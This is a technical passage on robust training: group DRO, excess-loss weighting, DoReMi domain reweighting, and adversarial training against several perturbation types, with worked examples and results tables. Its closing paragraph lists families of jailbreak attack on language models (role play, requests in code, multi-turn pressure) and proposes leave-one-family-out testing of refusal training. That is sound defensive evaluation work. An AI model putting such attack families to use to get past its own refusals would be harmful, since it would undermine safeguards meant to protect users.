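Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that for some models the weights do not affect the final result. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change is always a combination of those inputs, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so every run from the same starting point that reaches zero loss ends with the same parameters.

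A linear model trained from zero parameters on two inputs, (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and (0, 1, 1) with target 0, converges to (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) whether the first example has 10% of the weight or 90%. This is the only linear combination of the two inputs that fits both targets. Zhai and colleagues tested this on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that plain training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

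The result extends to very wide networks, where the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and plainly trained networks shrinks to zero as the width grows, provided the weights converge to positive values. Multiplicative weights meets this condition when the losses fall fast enough that their sums stay finite. A mild penalty doesn't help either. If the regularised network's training loss falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of plain training by at most O(√ε), so a penalty has to raise the training loss noticeably before the weights can matter.

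For fixed corruptions, each corrupted photograph is another training example, so the theorem also applies to weights on perturbation types. It does not cover attacks, because the altered images change with the network. But the same symptom can appear with attacks, as in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks, which made no errors on attacked training images. The theorem also assumes endless training and networks much wider than those in use, so it explains the experiments but does not predict how large the effect will be in a particular network.

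One remedy adjusts for how badly the network overfits each group. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. This raised the worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It would not help with simulated corruptions, because every type has the same number of photographs, and adding the same constant to every loss leaves the weights unchanged. Updating the weights on held-back images, as Awasthi and colleagues did, is the better choice for simulated corruptions.

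### How much the changing weights add

Much of group DRO's advantage comes from giving small groups a larger share of the training, which fixed weights can also do. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with a wider search over settings. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with plain training, 88.0% with equal sampling of all groups and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling failed only on MultiNLI, where it reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for plain training and 77.7% for group DRO.

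Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried the even simpler method of discarding examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. They tested 50 combinations of settings for each method and added a fourth data set, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
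|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead in the last column comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for discarding, which trained seven times as fast. Plain training also did far better here than in the 2019 experiments, so part of the original gap was probably due to tuning. Group labels mattered most for choosing the final network. When Idrissi and colleagues chose it by average accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points.

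Simulated corruptions are balanced from the start, so the corresponding baseline is training with equal weights. Results on MultiNLI suggest that changing the weights might beat this baseline when some groups are harder than others for reasons other than their size.

Group DRO remains in use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared it with a method that retrains only a network's last layer, using small data sets, most with 800 training examples. Group DRO generally corrected the networks more strongly but took longer to converge. On one artificial data set, it raised accuracy on minority examples from almost zero to about half but lowered accuracy on the majority. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) tunes a version of group DRO on a small validation set with group labels, and reports better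 results than five baselines that need few or no such labels.

### A type that cannot be learned

Sometimes the loss on a perturbation type is high because the perturbation has destroyed the information needed to classify the image. Severe blur can make a 3 and an 8 identical, so no network can tell them apart. Suppose there are two models, P and Q, and no model does better than Q on the second perturbation type.

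| Model | Loss on type 1 | Loss on type 2 | Worst-type loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

The worst-type rule selects Q, which gives up 0.5 on type 1 to gain 0.02 on type 2. Mixing P and Q doesn't help, since type 2 is the worst type for every mixture. In the repeated game with η = 0.5, the learner returns P for nine rounds while weight builds up on type 2. Once type 2 has more than 25 times the weight of type 1, the learner switches to Q and returns it in every later round.

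The remedy is to subtract from each loss the lowest loss that any model can reach on that type. Write b_i for this lowest loss, here 0.1 and 0.88. The excess loss of model x on type i is L_i(x) − b_i, and the new aim is

min over x of max over i of [ L_i(x) − b_i ]

P now has excess losses of 0 and 0.02, and Q has 0.5 and 0, so P's worst excess loss is much smaller. The best mixture draws P about 96% of the time and has a worst excess loss of 0.019.

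Using excess losses requires little change to the game. The same training oracle works because, under fixed weights, the subtracted amount is the same for every model. The regret bound still holds because excess losses also lie between 0 and 1. The oracle's guarantee carries over if its error is an additive δ, but not if it is a multiplicative factor α. For example, with α = 1.1 and all the weight on type 2, the oracle may return a model with a loss of 0.968, which is an excess loss of 0.088 when the best possible is zero.

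The developer also has to estimate every b_i by training a specialist network for each perturbation type. If each specialist's loss is within β of the lowest loss on its type, the bound on the worst excess loss rises by at most β.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) developed this objective in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* and solved it with the same kind of game. (They call excess loss "regret", which is different from the weighting player's regret.) In their example, a single number must predict two sources with low squared error. The first source always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Predicting 0.3 has expected losses of 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. The worst-type rule selects 0.6, even though 0.3 is much closer to the first source's mean and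 only slightly further from the second's. The worst excess loss is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3, so minimizing it selects 0.3.

Subtracting the lowest loss on each type can also lead to a worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang give three models whose losses on two types are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5 + ε, 0.4), for a small ε. The lowest losses are 0 on type 1 and 0.4 on type 2, so the models' worst excess losses are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 + ε. The excess rule picks the second model, although the third is far better on type 2 and almost equal on type 1. This happens because the lowest loss on type 1 comes from the first model, which fails completely on type 2.

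A learner that may mix models avoids that mistake. With ε = 0.01, the best mixture under the excess rule draws the first model 46% of the time and the third 54%, and never uses the second. Its worst excess loss is 0.28. But this mixture's loss on type 2 is 0.68, whereas the worst-type rule would hold both losses to 0.46. The excess rule suits types that differ in unavoidable noise, but the worst-type loss is the better choice if a high loss is dangerous whatever its cause.

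Restricting the weightings, for instance because fog never makes up more than a tenth of the inputs, makes the computation harder. The lowest loss under a mixed weighting is not the weighted sum of the b_i, because one model has to handle all the types. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out that finding the worst weighting can then be NP-hard, in a setting where a model trained on several labelled sources has to work on a new one.

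### Excess loss in language models

Excess-loss weighting is best known for its use in language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Their training text comes from domains such as web pages, books and program code, some less predictable than others. A weighting player that used plain losses would favour the least predictable text.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) train a small reference model on the default mixture. They then train a second small model with group DRO, using its loss minus the reference model's loss on each domain. They average the domain weights over all training steps, discard the second model, and train a large model from scratch on text sampled with the averaged weights.

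With small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion, the new weights raised average accuracy on five question-answering and completion tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The large model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and finding the weights added only 8% to the computation. The method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%, but the loss still fell in all 22 domains.

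The game's theoretical guarantee applies to the averaged models, but Xie and colleagues keep the averaged weights instead, so the guarantee does not cover their method. In the running example with A, B and C, the best reply to the average weights was B alone, with a worst-type loss of 0.5. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the losses are convex, some weighting has the most robust model among its best replies. They also give a non-convex example where the most robust model has a worst loss of 0.6, but training under any fixed weights leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.

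The reference model is also a compromise across domains rather than the best possible model for each. The update counts negative excess losses on single tokens as zero, so noise does not cancel. If the new model is 0.5 worse than the reference on half the tokens of a domain and 0.5 better on the other half, the average excess loss is zero, but the update uses 0.25. This brings back some of the bias towards noisy domains.

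The weights are not very stable. A one-billion-parameter proxy put the most additional weight on a different collection of web text. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that the weight on arXiv papers was 0.251 after the small model had trained for 1,000 steps and 0.057 after 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) attributes oscillating weights to noisy domain losses when training passes over the text only once.

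DoReMi now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, and it usually, but not always, improves on fixed proportions. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), equal sampling gave a perplexity of 4.13 (lower is better), DoReMi 3.30, a simple rule based on current losses 3.10, and the paper's own method 3.09. *DataFlex* (2026) trained a model of three billion parameters on six billion tokens and found perplexity about 5% lower with DoReMi than with natural proportions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 25.17% to 25.62%, but the gain means little because guessing among the four answers would give 25%. *Aioli* (2024) found that existing methods for setting the mixture did worse than equal sampling on at least one of six data sets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity.

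The same update can also be used in later stages of training, because it needs only one loss per category. When a model learns from people's preferences between answers, the categories can be groups of people, and the weights keep the majority from deciding everything. Some groups will disagree among themselves more than others, which limits how low their loss can go. Using plain losses would shift weight towards the most divided group, so excess losses are safer.

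### One attack that sets every update

The maximum scheme trains on the most harmful attack for each image, and the same attack may be the most harmful every time. *Cooperation or Competition* calls this player domination and analyses it in a model like Tramèr and Boneh's, with one strong feature and d weak ones. A linear classifier that uses the weak features spreads its reliance over all of them, so an ℓ∞ attack's small shifts to each feature add up. With d = 10,000, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.08 can dominate even an ℓ1 attack of radius 400.

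Training then never settles. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker can shift each weak feature by more than its mean. The shifted features point to the wrong label, so the best classifier for the altered data reverses their signs. The attacker responds by pushing the other way, which makes the original signs best again. The maximum scheme and the stepwise method of Maini and colleagues both keep flipping between these two classifiers. This is another best-reply cycle like the one between A and B, and a guarantee for averaged models is designed for such cycles.

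According to a further theorem, domination raises the loss under every attack if the losses are smooth and strongly convex. This cannot be right for plain gradient descent, because with the step sizes the theorem allows, each step lowers the dominating attack's own loss.

During training, the proposed remedy multiplies each attack's radius by the length of its gradient divided by the length of the middle gradient. If the three gradients have lengths 4, 2 and 1, the first radius doubles, the second stays the same and the third halves. The table gives union accuracies in per cent, under gradient attacks for MNIST and AutoAttack for CIFAR-10.

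| Scheme | MNIST, fixed radii | MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, fixed radii | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 21.2 | 61.3 | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| Worst norm at each step | 59.7 | 62.1 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Average | 55.4 | 59.2 | 36.6 | 42.5 |

Domination is a doubtful explanation for these gains. On MNIST, the maximum scheme's network was weakest against ℓ∞ attacks, at 21.2%, compared with about 67% against each of the other two. If ℓ∞ attacks had dominated its training, we would expect it to be strongest against them. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain, 5.9 points, was over the average scheme, which no attack can dominate. The 40-point gain on MNIST also starts from an unusually low figure, since Maini and colleagues got 42.1% from the maximum scheme at the same radii.

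One attack can still dominate under multiplicative weights. If its loss stays above the others by a fixed amount, its share of the weight approaches one. This is the correct solution to the game if the learner cannot reduce the gap. Otherwise, the learner's response shifts weight back to the other attacks. Changing the radii, however, changes the perturbation types themselves, so losses from different rounds do not belong to one game and the guarantee no longer holds.

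Attacks also differ in how quickly the gradient changes as the network's parameters change. Gradient descent is stable only if its steps are small compared with the inverse of this rate, so a step that suits one attack may be too long for another. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* therefore gives each attack its own step length. Since the rates are unknown, it makes the step inversely proportional to the attack's current loss. With losses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the steps are 2, 1 and 0.67 times the usual length.

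This rule is the reverse of multiplicative weights, because the most harmful attack gets the smallest step. Dividing a loss's gradient by the loss gives the gradient of its logarithm, so each step goes in the direction that lowers the product of the losses, not their maximum. The rule also assumes that the lowest possible loss under every attack is zero, so it would treat an attack that no network can fully resist as one that needs short steps.

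On CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy averaged over three attacks to 59.2%, from 56.9% with the average scheme. Accuracy under ℓ∞, the hardest attack, rose from 43.9% to 46.6%, even though that attack had less influence. The change in step length probably helped the optimisation as a whole. Stepwise training still did better on ℓ∞, with 49.9%. Averaging the parameters over the later part of training improved four existing schemes by 1.6 to 3.4 points, about as much as the new weighting did, so comparisons between weightings need to use the same parameter averaging for each.

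### When loss and error disagree

Developers train networks to minimize cross-entropy, but they usually care about classification errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this difference undermines adversarial training, because an attack can raise the cross-entropy without causing an error.

Suppose there are ten labels and the attacker can reach two altered versions of an image. For the first, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one other label 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.1 each. For the second, it gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so the attacker chooses the first. But the network misclassifies only the second version, so training on the first does nothing to remove the error.

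Robey and colleagues conclude that the learner and the attacker need different objectives. The learner can soundly minimise cross-entropy, because a low cross-entropy implies few errors. The attacker should maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The network errs exactly when some wrong label has a positive margin. Their attack runs one search for every wrong label and keeps the altered image with the largest margin. The game is then not zero-sum, because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss.

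The attack works well as a test of robustness. With 30 steps and no restarts, it gave accuracy figures within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks. As a training method, it was about level with ordinary adversarial training when comparing the best network from each, at 44.3% and 44.4% under a strong gradient attack. Its final network was ahead, with 44.1% against 42.6%, because ordinary adversarial training had begun to overfit. The size of ordinary training's drop is uncertain, because its final network scored only 39.9% under a simpler attack that should have been weaker.

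Cross-entropy still provides some guarantee. A misclassified image has a probability of at most one half on the correct label, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the attacker finds the highest cross-entropy for every image, the error rate under attack is at most the average of these values divided by ln 2. This bound only helps when the losses are low, and it would not rule out the error in the example above. With two labels, the objection to cross-entropy disappears, because cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin does, so an attacker who maximises one also maximises the other.

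Theorists had disagreed about the related question of whether minimising a convenient loss under attack also minimises the error under attack. Robey and colleagues recount that two groups argued in 2020 and 2022 that no convex loss has this property for linear models, and that Pranjal Awasthi and co-authors disputed part of that claim in 2021. Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora later proved that a two-label method in which the attacker maximises a modified cross-entropy converges. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates the case for separate objectives.

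The weighting player can make the same mistake with whole perturbation types. Suppose that under blur the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 on every image and spreads the rest evenly over nine labels. It makes no errors, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.92. Under noise, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 80% of the images and 0.2 on the others, which it misclassifies. Its error rate is 20%, but its loss is only 0.33. A player that uses cross-entropy moves weight to blur, where there are no errors to correct. Updating the weights on error rates avoids this, but the training oracle must then nearly minimize the error rate.

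### Perturbation types that are not on the list

The guarantee covers every mixture of the listed perturbation types, so it holds for a camera whose images are blurred on some days and noisy on others, in any proportion. It does not limit the loss on unlisted types. In the running example, the even mix of A and B has a worst-case loss of 0.3 across the listed types, but its loss under fog could still be 1.

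An assumption about how fog compares with blur and noise can extend the bound to fog. If, for every model in the ensemble, the loss under fog is at most κ above the loss under some fixed mixture of blur and noise, then the ensemble's loss under fog is at most κ above the bound. Checking whether κ is small requires testing on foggy images.

Training a network against one attack and testing it on others gives some idea of how much protection carries over. The figures below, from *Cooperation or Competition*, are percentages for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

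| Trained against | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ2 only | 23.8 | 63.0 | 26.1 |
| ℓ∞ only | 6.2 | 57.4 | 48.0 |
| All three, average scheme | 49.7 | 65.4 | 37.0 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks protected the network almost as well against ℓ2 attacks as training against ℓ2 did, but gave it almost no protection against ℓ1. Adding the missing attacks to training raised accuracy under ℓ1 attacks by 43.5 points and lowered it under ℓ∞ attacks by 11 points.

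The row of zeros needs careful reading because the same ℓ1 network had an accuracy of 90.8% under the gradient attack used in training. The smoothness-weighting experiments found a similar pattern, with 89.8% under ℓ1 and 0% under the other two norms. AutoAttack suggests that the network never resisted ℓ1 attacks at all, rather than that its robustness failed to transfer. Testing a network on unlisted types is therefore informative only if it passes a strong test on the listed ones.

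How a developer divides perturbations into types also matters. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained group DRO on data that included faces and online comments, grouping the same data in different ways. Some groupings raised the worst-group accuracy above the baseline and others lowered it. Merging mild and severe blur into one type, for example, replaces two losses with their average, which can hide a failure under severe blur. Listing a type twice does less harm because the worst-type loss stays the same, though the type starts with double weight.

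The same limit applies when a developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests. The types can be families of attack, such as role play, requests in code, or pressure over many turns, and the weights can shift toward whichever family succeeds most often. The resulting bound covers any mixture of those families, but attackers have every reason to look for a new one. For each family, the developer can train on the others and measure the loss on the one left out. This takes m additional training runs and gives no guarantee, but it estimates how the model will do against an attack the developer did not anticipate, at least if that attack resembles the present ones about as much as they resemble each other.
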